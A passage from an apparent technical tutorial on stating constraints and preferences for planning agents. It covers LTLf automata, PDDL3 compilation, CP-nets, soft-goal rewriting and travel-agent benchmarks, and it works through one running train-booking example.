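These constraints describe states, not actions. If the agent cancelled the Thursday ticket and rebooked the same seat in a single action, every state would still include the ticket, so `always` would be satisfied. Gerevini and Long saw the value of referring to actions but left it for later. They also left out "next", because several things can happen at once in a plan. If a taxi pulled up just after the agent bought a ticket, its arrival would create a new state, and a rule that the receipt must come "next" would fail because of an unrelated event.

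### Approval before purchase as an automaton

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a sequence one item at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, a 2020 paper, notes that LTLf is strictly less expressive than regular expressions, which describe exactly what finite automata can recognise. Every LTLf formula therefore has an equivalent automaton, though the automaton can be far larger than the formula. Some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula, such as one that checks whether the agent has made an even number of payments.

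For the purchase of one ticket, the rule that approval comes first needs three conditions:

| Condition | Neither approved nor bought | Approved, not bought | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Approved | Broken |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The automaton starts in Waiting, reads the facts in each state of the plan and moves to the condition in the matching cell. It accepts the plan if it finishes in Waiting or Approved. Here are the two plans for train C:

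| State | Permitted plan | Automaton | Forbidden plan | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Waiting | Start | Waiting |
| 1 | Get approval | Approved | Buy ticket | Broken |
| 2 | Buy ticket | Approved | Get approval | Broken |
| 3 | Travel | Approved | Travel | Broken |

The late approval in the forbidden plan has no effect, because no transition leads out of the Broken state. A plan that buys nothing, perhaps because a colleague offers a lift, ends in Waiting and passes. The LTL formula "not bought until approved" would reject that plan, because "until" requires the approval to arrive eventually. The formula that matches the automaton uses "weak until", which drops this requirement.

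### How planners enforce constraints

A planner can run the automaton during its search. Each state the planner considers then includes the automaton's condition as well as the facts about the world, and it discards any state marked Broken without searching further from there.

How early a planner can reject a plan depends on the constraint. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a planner can drop an unfinished plan as soon as an action breaks an `always` constraint, but has to complete a plan before rejecting it for failing a condition on the last state. With a deadline, the planner can work backwards from the time limit. In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver a crate by time 25. Unloading takes 2 units of time and each of the two drives takes 10, so the truck must arrive by 23, pass the intermediate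 stop by 13 and leave the depot by 3. The planner can discard any plan in which the truck is still at the depot at time 4.

Running automata enlarges the search, because the same state of the world can now appear with different histories. With ten constraints that each have two usable conditions, one state of the world could appear in up to 1,024 versions.

The alternative is to compile the constraints away, which means rewriting the problem so that a planner with no support for constraints can solve it. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, do this by adding facts that serve as a memory. For the approval rule, the action of asking gains the effect `(seen-approved ?leg)`, and `buy` gains a precondition:

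```lisp
(:action buy
  :parameters (?leg)
  :precondition (and (on-sale ?leg) (>= (budget) (price ?leg))
                     (seen-approved ?leg))
  :effect (and (ticket ?leg) (bought ?leg)
               (decrease (budget) (price ?leg))))
```

The new fact corresponds to the automaton's Approved condition. The Broken condition is unnecessary because the planner can no longer take the action that leads to it. A `sometime` constraint works similarly. Its fact becomes true when the constraint's condition is first met, and the compiler adds that fact to the goal.

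`sometime-before` requires only that the traveller approved the train at some point before the purchase. If the traveller approves train C and then withdraws the approval, the rewritten action's precondition, `seen-approved`, remains true and the agent may still buy. An author who wants the approval to be current should make `approved` itself a precondition.

The size of the compiled problem and the time compiling takes depend on how the compiler handles general actions such as "buy any leg". TCORE, an established compiler, first writes out a separate action for every combination of objects. Mantenoglou and colleagues tested it on 280 problems from the seven domains of a recent planning competition, and the compiled problems averaged about 21,000 actions each. Their own two compilers keep the actions general and produced problems averaging seven and eight actions. They took less than a tenth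 of a second on average, compared with about five seconds for TCORE.

The smaller files made little difference to how many problems a planner could solve. It solved 245 of the 280 problems after TCORE rewrote them, and 238 and 246 with the two new compilers. A fourth compiler, which first translates each constraint into an automaton, could not handle two of the seven domains. On the 200 problems in the other five, the planner solved 158 with this compiler and between 165 and 173 with the others. TCORE did best on problems with hundreds of constraints.

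One of the new compilers detects a violation only when the planner tries to take the next action, which can waste a lot of work. The other works out in advance which constraints each action would violate. In one group of problems, the planner examined an average of 408,214 states with the first compiler and 224 with the second, but it solved slightly more problems with the first.

Agents built on language models often work without a planner, but a monitor can run the same automaton alongside them and block forbidden actions. *AgentLTL* (2026) applies temporal logic to the recorded steps of such agents to measure, enforce and train compliance with procedures. A monitor that only blocks forbidden actions can still allow a step that leaves no permitted way to finish the task. If the agent buys the ticket for train E for 360 euros, the monitor allows it because the purchase breaks no constraint.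 The monitor then correctly blocks the 90-euro hotel room, leaving the traveller with a ticket to Lyon but no room. A planner would have rejected the train because no permitted plan includes it.

### How people misread the formulas

Planners and monitors enforce a formula exactly as written, so a mistake in the formula makes the agent behave incorrectly. A group at Brown University began studying such mistakes after two of its members attended a robot planning talk where the speaker explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed.

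Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, first collected typical errors from a class of 90 students, and then tested two later classes and a group of researchers who had used LTL before. The participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. A second study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested five more groups, three of them on both LTL and LTLf. The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrong:

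| Group | People | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23 | 47 |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15 | 28 |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24 | 47 |
| Students of planning with LTLf, 2023 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| Students of planning with LTLf, 2024 | 18 | 16 | 25 |
| Researchers at an LTLf symposium, 2023 | 24 | 20 | 34 |
| Beginners, before any lecture | 31 | 48 | 66 |
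| Beginners, after a lecture | 24 | 39 | 63 |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences mean little. The symposium's researchers also had no refresher on LTLf, and some hurried to finish in the 15 minutes allotted. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and someone who instructs an agent has to write them.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) report in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* that it was also the most common mistake among users of the group's online tutor, where about 254 people had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions, 23 per cent of them wrongly. Without "always", the Lyon traveller's formula about the Thursday ticket would apply only to the first state, at noon on Monday, when the ticket is intact whatever the agent does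 next, so option F would pass.

"Until" in LTL is easy to misread because the everyday word has more than one meaning. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 overlooked that the second condition must eventually come true. Others expected the first condition to stop holding once the second came true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most listeners would expect the motor to stop there, but the LTL formula allows it to keep running.

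Experts also wrote formulas that were too weak. When asked to express that a red light is on exactly once, 14 people across four of the groups in the second study wrote the equivalent of "eventually, red is on and from the next state it is always off". This describes the last time the light is on, but allows it to be on earlier too. An agent given the same formula for payments could pay five times, as long as it eventually stopped.

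Gerevini and Long, who designed PDDL3, seem to have made a slip with "until" themselves. In their 2005 report, they describe `(at-most-once p)` as equivalent to a formula in which p, once true, stays true until it is false for good. By their definition of "until", p must then eventually become false. A traveller who goes to Lyon once and is still there when the plan finishes satisfies `at-most-once` as they define it, but not the formula. The formula should have used "weak until".

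Judging whether a correct formula is sufficient for its purpose is harder still. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a simplified game of capture the flag and a set of constraints in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time intervals and numerical limits. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the constraints would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet them. They were right 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve the constraints, and were wrong more often than right when the constraints allowed a loss. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Presenting the constraints as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

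Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

People may do better with examples than with formulas. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool that takes several candidate formulas, finds runs that some candidates accept and others reject, and asks the user to judge those runs. It drops a candidate after two judgements against it. For the approval rule, the case of the colleague's lift would distinguish "until" from "weak until", and a traveller could judge it without knowing either term. In the study, novices who used the tool matched people with training in LTL. They judged a median of 8 runs for three candidates and 13 for nine.

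If every candidate is wrong, the tool can at best report that none fits. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that instead learns an LTLf formula from a teacher, who labels runs and answers questions in ordinary language. In tests, the program found every target formula with few questions, but a study with human users is still to come.

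### The constraint nobody wrote

None of this helps if the traveller never mentions the other bookings, because a planner that follows its instructions perfectly will then choose option F.

One reply is to penalise changes that the user did not ask for. For the agent to choose train C over F, the penalty for altering a booking would have to exceed 110 euros, the difference in price, and be higher still to outweigh the later start that F allows. But booking C also changes things, including the traveller's bank balance and the number of seats left on the train. If every change carries a heavy penalty, the plan with the best score is to do nothing. Someone therefore has to decide which changes count, and a list that includes existing bookings supplies much of the missing clause.

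The penalty also needs a baseline to measure changes against. Suppose that on Monday afternoon a colleague cancels the traveller's Friday hotel, as they had agreed. If the baseline is the situation at noon, before the cancellation, the agent has a reason to book the hotel again to reduce the penalty. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent isn't penalized for the cancellation. But without the agent the traveller would have missed the meeting, so everything that results from attending counts as a side effect.

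Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer unstated constraints from the state of the environment. They argue that doing nothing is an appealing baseline because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an action is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. This arrangement is also evidence of what people want. The paper's algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that a person has been acting for some time before the agent arrives, and infers which preferences would have led that person to produce the current state. In small demonstration environments, it learned to avoid side effects and to carry out tasks that nobody had stated.

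For the trip, an agent using this method would start from the Thursday ticket. A traveller who did not care about Thursday's train would probably not have bought a ticket for it, so the agent should hesitate to give it up. The type of ticket is evidence too, because a traveller who paid extra for a flexible fare may have expected to change it. But an employer's system could have booked the ticket automatically, or the traveller could have forgotten to cancel it. The agent would also be inferring a preference, not a prohibition, so even if it correctly concluded that the traveller valued Thursday's train, it might still give up the ticket to save 110 euros.

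A language model can make similar guesses from its general knowledge of people, without simulating anyone's past. The best agent in the travel test by Qi and colleagues met unstated needs less than half the time. Those needs concerned facilities rather than damage to existing plans, so the result is only a rough guide to how well an agent would protect the Thursday ticket. An agent that suspects a limit can ask about it before acting, and a clear answer would give it a constraint that a planner can enforce.

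## Preferences among acceptable plans

After a planner has enforced every constraint, the Lyon traveller still has three journeys to choose from. Flight A goes against the wish to take the train, train B against the wish to sleep at home, and train C against the wish not to leave before 6:00. The agent needs more information from the traveller to choose among them. How much it needs depends on the language used to state the preferences. PDDL3 requires the most because every preference must have a number.

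### Weights in PDDL3

In PDDL3 an author can label a condition as a preference and name it. The expression `(is-violated name)` counts how many preferences with that name a plan fails, and a metric combines these counts into one number for the planner to minimise. Suppose the actions in the model record whether the traveller went by train, slept at home and left early. The hard constraints stay as they were, and the wishes become:

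```lisp
(:goal (and (at meeting)
  (preference train (by-train))
  (preference home  (slept-at-home))
  (preference late  (not (left-early)))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 5 (is-violated train))
                     (* 4 (is-violated home))
                     (* 3 (is-violated late))))
```

Plan A has a penalty of 5, B has 4 and C has 3, so C is the best plan. Raising the last weight from 3 to 6 increases C's penalty to 6 and makes B the best plan.

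Each of these three journeys fails exactly one preference, so the planner selects the one whose failed preference has the smallest weight. Weights of 500, 4 and 3 would also select C. The sizes of the weights start to matter when a plan fails two preferences. Suppose the only journeys left are flight A and a night train that leaves at 1:00 on Tuesday. The night train fails both the night at home and the later start, so its failed weights add up to 7, and the planner books the flight, which has a total of 5. With weights of 9, 4 and 3, the planner would book the night train, although the order of importance is the same. A traveller who can rank the three wishes may still not know whether avoiding a plane matters more than the other two together.

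Weights are easier to interpret if the metric also includes something the traveller already measures, such as money. If it includes the price in euros, each weight becomes the amount the traveller would pay to have that wish met. B would then rank first only if avoiding an early start were worth at least 170 euros more than sleeping at home, and taking the train at least 130 euros more, which are comparisons a person could make.

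Gerevini and Long acknowledge that the right weights can be hard to find. For a preference to outrank travel time, for example, its weight must exceed the largest difference in time between any two plans, which the person setting it may not know. They suggest replacing the time t with 1 − 1/t, which is always less than 1, and giving the preference a weight of 1. This works only if every plan takes at least one unit of time. For a plan that takes a quarter of a unit, the expression equals −3, so a fast plan that violates the preference can beat a slower one that satisfies it.

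The total also depends on whether `preference` comes before or after `forall`. In an example from Gerevini and Long, the preference is for a group of tourists to visit Paris. Suppose three of the ten tourists never get there. If `preference` comes first, the file states a single preference that all of them visit Paris, and the count of violations is 1. If `forall` comes first, the file states a separate preference for each tourist, and the count is 3.

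The first version of PDDL3 does not measure how badly a plan fails a preference, so leaving at 5:59 gets the same penalty as leaving at 3:00. Gerevini and Long list degrees of violation, conditional preferences and priorities without numbers as possible extensions. They chose simple weights partly because a competition needs an unambiguous way to rank plans. The organisers could also set the weights themselves. In one problem about buying goods and storing them in a depot, the weights ranged from 1 to 13.

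Ordinary users have nobody to do this for them. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) notes that many users lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to state their preferences in such detail. A system can instead infer weights from choices. *TripScore* (2025) infers the weights for an itinerary-scoring program from travel experts' choices between pairs of plans. Nobody has to specify the weights, but they reflect what experts generally consider a good trip, which may be quite different from what an individual traveller wants.

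### Ranking plans with PP and LPP

Son and Pontelli avoid weights in their language, PP. Its simplest statement is a "basic desire", a formula that uses temporal logic operators to describe a trajectory. An author can also order several desires by importance, which ranks plans the way `CASCADE` ranks rows in Preference SQL.

A desire can make a plan longer. In one of Son and Pontelli's examples, someone has to get to school and would like to have coffee on arrival. The best plan includes a detour to a coffee shop, which getting to school does not require.

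PP can also combine rankings without putting one above the other, using `&` or `|`. With `&`, a plan is better only if it is better under every ranking. The operator `|` applies the Pareto principle, like `AND` in Preference SQL. Suppose the traveller lifted the ban on changing other bookings, so that option F became eligible. F satisfies all three wishes, and A satisfies two. F beats A under `|` but not under `&`, because both options let the traveller sleep at home and so tie on that wish. Neither operator can rank A, B and C.

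To reduce this incomparability, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith extended PP into a language now known as LPP in *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences* (2006). In LPP, the person stating a preference gives each alternative a value from 0 (fully satisfactory) to 1 (not satisfactory at all). In their example, Claire is choosing dinner and gives pizza 0, spaghetti 0.4 and crêpes 0.5, which means she strongly prefers pizza and finds the other two about equal. A plan in which she eats both pizza and crêpes scores 0, because only the best alternative counts.

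The Lyon traveller might choose these values:

| Wish | Value of each alternative |
|---|---|
| Transport | Train 0, plane 0.7 |
| Monday night | At home 0, elsewhere 0.5 |
| Departure | 6:00 or later 0, from 5:00 to 6:00 0.2, earlier 0.9 |

Leaving at 3:00 is now worse than leaving at 5:59. In LPP, `&` gives a plan the worst of its values, so A scores 0.7, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.2. C ranks first because lower scores are better. This method ignores smaller failures, so a plan to take a 5:30 train after a night at a friend's house would score the same as B, 0.5, even though B fails only one wish. Some other LPP methods, such as adding up the values, would rank B above that plan.

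LPP can compare any two plans, so either one is better or they tie. A tie means that the traveller does not mind which plan the agent chooses, which is different from incomparability, where the traveller has not said. Suppose the author leaves out the values and records each wish only as met or failed. A, B and C then tie under every method that does not use an order of importance. An agent could take the tie as permission to pick any of them, although the traveller never gave that permission.

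Bienvenu and colleagues call their preferences qualitative, and the values can be words such as "good", "indifferent" and "bad" instead of numbers. However, the traveller still has to decide whether a bad night is as bad as a bad means of transport. This requires a common scale for unrelated wishes, so LPP only partly avoids the difficulty with weights.

### Conditional preference networks

Preferences often depend on circumstances. LPP can attach a condition to a preference, and a conditional preference network, or CP-net, is built around such conditions. Boutilier and colleagues interpret each statement in a CP-net as applying when all else is equal. They quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant that it was better than a square table of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table was better than any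 square one.

A CP-net is a graph with one node for each feature of the outcome. An arrow from one feature to another means that preferences about the second depend on the first, and each node has a table of preferences for every case. Consider a different Lyon traveller, who cares only about the transport and where to spend Monday night:

| Feature | Case | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Always | Train over plane |
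| Monday night | Going by train | Hotel over home |
| Monday night | Flying | Home over hotel |

The graph has one arrow, from transport to Monday night. The order of the three journeys follows in three steps:

1. B and C both use the train, but B includes a hotel and C a night at home. For train journeys the traveller prefers the hotel, so B is better than C.
2. C and A both include a night at home, but C uses the train and A the plane. The traveller prefers the train, so C is better than A.
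3. B is better than C and C is better than A, so B is better than A.

The plans rank in the order B, C, A. Combining a flight with a hotel would rank last, because plan A is better than that combination in the same way.

Each comparison in steps 1 and 2 changes one feature and keeps the other fixed. Boutilier and colleagues call a chain of such changes, from a worse outcome to a better one, an improving flipping sequence. They prove that if a CP-net's arrows form no cycle, it ranks one outcome above another exactly when such a chain leads from the second to the first. The chain may include unavailable outcomes, so if C sells out, B still ranks above A.

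C fails this traveller's wish about the night, and A fails the wish about transport. The net ranks C higher, although the traveller never said that transport mattered more. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as somewhat surprising. Anyone who draws an arrow only to show that one wish depends on another also gives higher priority to the wish at the start of the arrow.

Some preferences that sound reasonable are inconsistent. Suppose the traveller considers train and plane equally good, but wants a hotel with the train and a night at home before a flight. Train with hotel is then better than train with home, which is as good as plane with home. Plane with home is better than plane with hotel, which is as good as train with hotel. Train with hotel would therefore have to be better than itself. One remedy is to treat transport and accommodation as a single feature with four values, and have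 the traveller rank those directly.

A CP-net is usually much shorter than a list of outcomes. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 outcomes, but if each feature depends on at most one other and there is no cycle, the traveller fills in fewer than 20 lines. A program can also find the best outcome quickly, by choosing the best value for each feature in turn, starting with those that don't depend on any others. For this traveller, it chooses the train and then the hotel, which gives B. If no trains are running, it starts from the plane and then chooses the night at home, which gives A.

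### When options cannot be compared

The original traveller's wishes do not depend on each other, so their CP-net has three features and no arrows. Changing journey A into C replaces the plane with a train, which is an improvement, but also replaces the later start with an early one, which is not. No chain of improvements connects any two of the three journeys, so the net does not rank them.

The arrows do not always determine which of two outcomes is better. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. The diner prefers fish soup with meat and vegetable soup with fish, and prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. A dinner of fish, vegetable soup and red wine violates only the preference for meat. A dinner of meat, vegetable soup and white wine violates the preferences about soup and wine. The main course has the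 highest priority, but the net does not specify whether violating that preference is worse than violating the two less important ones together.

An agent that only has to display the options can list them in any order consistent with the net, and Boutilier and colleagues give a fast method for finding one. But it should not treat the first option as the traveller's favourite. When it has to buy a ticket, it can rule out every journey that is worse than another available one, but it has to ask the traveller about the rest or choose among them arbitrarily.

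According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), deciding whether one option beats another is NP-hard even for CP-nets without cycles, although finding the best option overall takes only linear time. The difficulty hardly matters for a trip with three features, but it could for a product with dozens of options.

CP-nets also describe finished outcomes rather than trajectories. To express a preference about what happens during a journey, such as sleeping at home, someone must first work out its value for each journey and include it as a feature of the outcome. PP and LPP can express the same preference as a temporal formula.

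### Turning preferences into action costs

Many strong planners can minimise the total cost of a plan's actions but cannot handle preferences. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, describe how to rewrite a problem so that such planners can solve it. For each soft goal, the rewritten problem has an artificial hard goal, which the planner can achieve in two ways. A `collect` action costs nothing but requires the plan to have met the soft goal. A `forgo` action is available when the plan has failed the soft goal, and its cost is the weight of that goal. For the later start, the two actions are:

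```lisp
(:action collect-late
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (open-late) (not (left-early)))
  :effect (and (settled-late) (not (open-late))))
(:action forgo-late
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (open-late) (left-early))
  :effect (and (settled-late) (not (open-late))
               (increase (total-cost) 3)))
```

Only another added action, `end`, can make the fact `end-mode` true, and no ordinary action is possible after it. Without this restriction, the planner could collect the later start on Monday night, while the traveller was still at home, and then put the traveller on the 5:10 train.

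The rewritten plan for C is to buy the ticket, travel, `end`, collect the train, collect the night at home and forgo the later start. If the ordinary actions add nothing to the total, it is 3, as under the PDDL3 metric.

Keyder and Geffner prove that this always selects the plan with the highest utility, which they define as the total weight of the soft goals a plan meets minus the cost of its actions. The cost of the rewritten plan is the cost of its ordinary actions plus the weights of the soft goals it fails, which equals the sum of all the weights minus the utility. The sum of the weights, 12 in this case, is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost rewritten plan has the highest utility.

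The planner could perform the last three steps in any of six orders, which would make it search the same plan six times. Keyder and Geffner therefore fix the order. They suggest that other researchers had earlier found the rewriting ineffective because they did not fix the order and used a poor method of estimating costs.

*On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extends the method to preferences about the whole trajectory, except those that involve clock times. For each preference, it adds a fact to record whether the plan has violated that preference, and adjusts every action that could affect the preference. If the preference is that the Thursday ticket should always be valid, for example, the action that swaps the ticket would also record a violation. The plan would then incur a penalty at the end, even if a later action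 swapped the ticket back.

### Results from the planning competitions

The 2006 International Planning Competition was the first to use PDDL3. HPlan-P, a planner that handles preferences directly, won the track for preferences without clock times. *Deterministic Planning in the Fifth International Planning Competition* (Gerevini and Saetti, 2009) found significant progress overall, but concluded that producing high-quality plans for problems with soft goals or constraints needed more research.

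Ordinary planners working on rewritten problems soon did better than the winner, HPlan-P. In *Planning with Always Preferences by Compilation into STRIPS with Action Costs*, Ceriani and Gerevini modified 60 problems from the 2006 competition so that they contained only soft goals and `always` preferences. HPlan-P solved 21 of them within 30 minutes, and LPRPG-P, a newer specialised planner, solved 56. Two ordinary planners, Mercury and LAMA, solved 58 and 59 after the preferences were rewritten as action costs.

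Keyder and Geffner had similar success with soft goals alone. They tested LAMA against three specialised planners on 110 problems, most of them from the 2008 competition. LAMA found or tied for the best plan on 97 problems, compared with 34 for the most successful specialised planner. On the 20 problems from the 2006 competition, LAMA found or tied for the best plan on 17, compared with 8 for SGPlan, which had won a track that year.

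Percassi and Gerevini's test used all 100 problems from the 2006 track that HPlan-P had won. For each problem, they divided the cost of the best known plan by the cost of the planner's own plan, so a perfect planner would score 100. They also calculated scores that took only one type of preference into account. The table shows four of the eight planners:

| Planner | All preferences (of 100) | Goods-buying problems (of 20) | Soft goals only (of 80) | `always` only (of 100) |
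|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA with added search pruning, rewritten problems | 78.51 | 8.34 | 66.94 | 88.91 |
| Fast Downward Stone Soup, rewritten problems | 77.66 | 7.03 | 68.16 | 87.59 |
| LPRPG-P, original problems | 69.78 | 18.74 | 70.47 | 52.52 |
| MIPlan, rewritten problems | 67.46 | 8.80 | 61.09 | 86.27 |

Five of the seven ordinary planners did better overall than LPRPG-P. But on the goods-buying problems, which have many soft goals, LPRPG-P scored about twice as much as the best ordinary planner. Keyder and Geffner are right that action costs can express anything soft goals can, but a planner that handles soft goals directly can still find much better plans when a problem has many soft goals.

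### Rules and past decisions

These planners all need someone to write the preferences formally. With a language model, users can instead state a rule in ordinary words or describe what they decided in the past. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested whether an agent does better with a rule and a related past decision than with the rule alone.

One of the rules is to arrive before a 9:00 meeting. The past decision attached to it is that the user, who once missed a meeting because of a delay, twice chose a 6:40 arrival over one at 8:35 and treats 90 minutes as the minimum margin. An agent with only the rule could put such a traveller on train C, which reaches Lyon at 8:50. If it also had the past decision, it would have good reason to choose B, the only acceptable journey that arrives at least 90 minutes early.

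The test consisted of 47 planning tasks for nine invented users. Each user had between two and five sets of preferences for different parts of life, such as work and family, and these could conflict. Some versions of the prompt ranked these parts of life and told the agent to resolve conflicts in that order. GPT-4o scored how well each plan followed the user's constraints, from 0 to 1:

| Information given to the agent | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
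|---|---|---|---|
| None about the user | 0.353 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Five similar past decisions, no rules | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| Rules without the instruction on conflicts | 0.501 | 0.722 | 0.887 |
| Rules with the instruction on conflicts | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
| Rules, instruction and a past decision for each rule | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.956 |

Adding past decisions to the rules improved Llama's score by 0.094, GPT-4o's by about 0.03 and Claude's by 0.002. With only 47 tasks, the test could reliably detect gains of at least 0.078 for Llama, 0.047 for GPT-4o and 0.017 for Claude, so only Llama's improvement is clear.

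Shah's main explanation is that the stronger models had little room to improve. Claude had a perfect score on 35 of the tasks without any past decisions. But the past decisions also added no new information in principle, because Shah generated them from the same user profiles as the rules. A real person's history might reveal preferences they had never put into words, but this test could not measure that benefit.

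Some of GPT-4o's small gain may also come from how Shah wrote the tasks. Twenty of them ended with a note describing how an agent that knew nothing about the user would fail. When Shah removed the notes, the benefit of past decisions on those tasks fell from 0.111 to 0.051. An earlier version of the study reported that past decisions helped regardless of the model, but after Shah corrected errors in the evaluation, the results did not show this.

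The instruction on conflicts affected the scores more than the past decisions did. Removing it lowered the scores by 0.209 for Llama, 0.106 for GPT-4o and 0.066 for Claude, although Shah treats the last figure as unresolved. When a second model judged a sample of the Llama and GPT-4o plans, its judgments of individual constraints often differed from GPT-4o's, but it ranked the six versions of the prompt in the same order. Shah's instruction ranked whole areas of life, such as work above family, rather than single wishes like the Lyon traveller's. Even so, the result suggests that an agent should ask which wishes take priority before looking for examples in the user's past. The much stronger models now available would probably gain even less from such examples.

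### How well agents meet soft preferences

According to *TripScore*, earlier travel-planning benchmarks such as TravelPlanner mainly treat planning as satisfying hard constraints. An agent could score well on them by returning any plan that meets those constraints, whatever the traveller preferred.

Some newer tests do measure preferences. *Trip+* (2026) tests agents in conversations where the user's needs and the available options change, and found that agents did worse on soft preferences than on explicit constraints. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored only 0.5184 on a measure based on a simulated user's judgement.

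More preferences make the task harder. *TravelEval* (2026) tested agents built on seven language models, with four reasoning strategies, on 1,150 travel requests and simulated each itinerary, including queues and traffic. Performance collapsed, rather than declining steadily, as users added preferences. The agents tended to keep to numerical limits such as the budget but neglect the preferences. If the budget is a hard constraint, agents are right to put it first, so neglecting preferences is a failure only when another plan within the budget would have met more of them.

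Agents also have to recognise which wishes are preferences. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a set of 650 tasks about planning group trips, assumes that people express strong wishes about attractions and food by naming something specific, such as the Forbidden City, and weaker ones by naming a category, such as museums. An agent could use this as a clue, but would sometimes be wrong. A traveller who is afraid of flying might insist on "the train", which is a category, and an agent that treated this as a mild preference could book flight A.

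## Rewards as a way of stating goals

A PDDL3 metric assigns one number to a finished plan. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, instead receives a numerical reward after every step and tries to make the total as large as possible, and these rewards are the only statement of the goal it gets.

### States, actions and discounted totals

At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, arrives in a new state (chance may affect which one) and receives a number called the reward. Its policy gives the action to take in each state, and learning consists of adjusting the policy to raise the expected total. The total is usually discounted:

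G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives later rewards less weight.

For the Lyon trip, suppose the state records everything the request mentions, including the money spent and where the traveller slept. A designer could give no reward until the traveller reaches the meeting on time without breaking either hard constraint. The reward would then be 10 points, plus 5 for taking the train, 4 for a night at home and 3 for the later start. Flight A earns 17 points, train B 18 and train C 19. Options D, E and F earn nothing.

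Discounting changes this order. A and C take two steps, buying and travelling, so with γ = 0.9 they are worth 15.3 and 17.1. B takes four steps because of the hotel, so it is worth 18 × 0.9³, or about 13.1. B drops from second to last, although the traveller never asked for a plan with few steps.

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from Silver and colleagues' later "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, that intelligence and its abilities serve to maximise reward. Sutton's hypothesis is the relevant one for stating goals, because it implies that a designer never needs any notation other than reward.

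### A request that no step-by-step reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the theorem behind the earlier example of going by train both ways or by plane both ways. In the paper's thought experiment, Alice has a task in mind, such as a set of acceptable policies, and writes a reward function so that Bob, who maximises reward, will do it. The theorem concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

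A small case takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the traveller says, "Book the outward and return journeys with the same company, X or Y." When the agent books the return, the state does not record which company it chose for the outward journey. Let o(X) and o(Y) be the rewards for booking the outward journey with each company, and b(X) and b(Y) the rewards for the journey back. Booking X and then Y earns V(XY) = o(X) + γb(Y), and the other totals have the same form. Adding up the two acceptable totals gives

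V(XX) + V(YY) = o(X) + o(Y) + γb(X) + γb(Y) = V(XY) + V(YX).

If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no choice of rewards works. For example, with no discount and rewards of 5 and 3 for going out with X and Y, and 4 and 1 for coming back with them, the totals are:

| Outward | Return | Total | Acceptable? |
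|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 9 | Yes |
| Y | X | 7 | No |
| X | Y | 6 | No |
| Y | Y | 4 | Yes |

Sometimes a reward can express a task only by adding a preference that the person never stated. Suppose the traveller accepts anything except Y both ways. If the three acceptable combinations have equal totals, then by the same equation YY has that total too. Giving 1 point for each booking with X puts all three above YY, but it also puts XX above the other two, which the traveller didn't ask for.

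*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward can make a set of policies equally good and better than all others exactly when the set can be defined by listing the permitted actions for each state separately. Any mixture of permitted actions must then be acceptable. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test, because an agent that goes north in one square and east in the next mixes two acceptable policies but breaks the rule. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" also fails, because a reward that makes all three moves optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

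These tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble what people ask for, but a traveller who would accept either of two quite different trips is also asking for a set of dissimilar policies.

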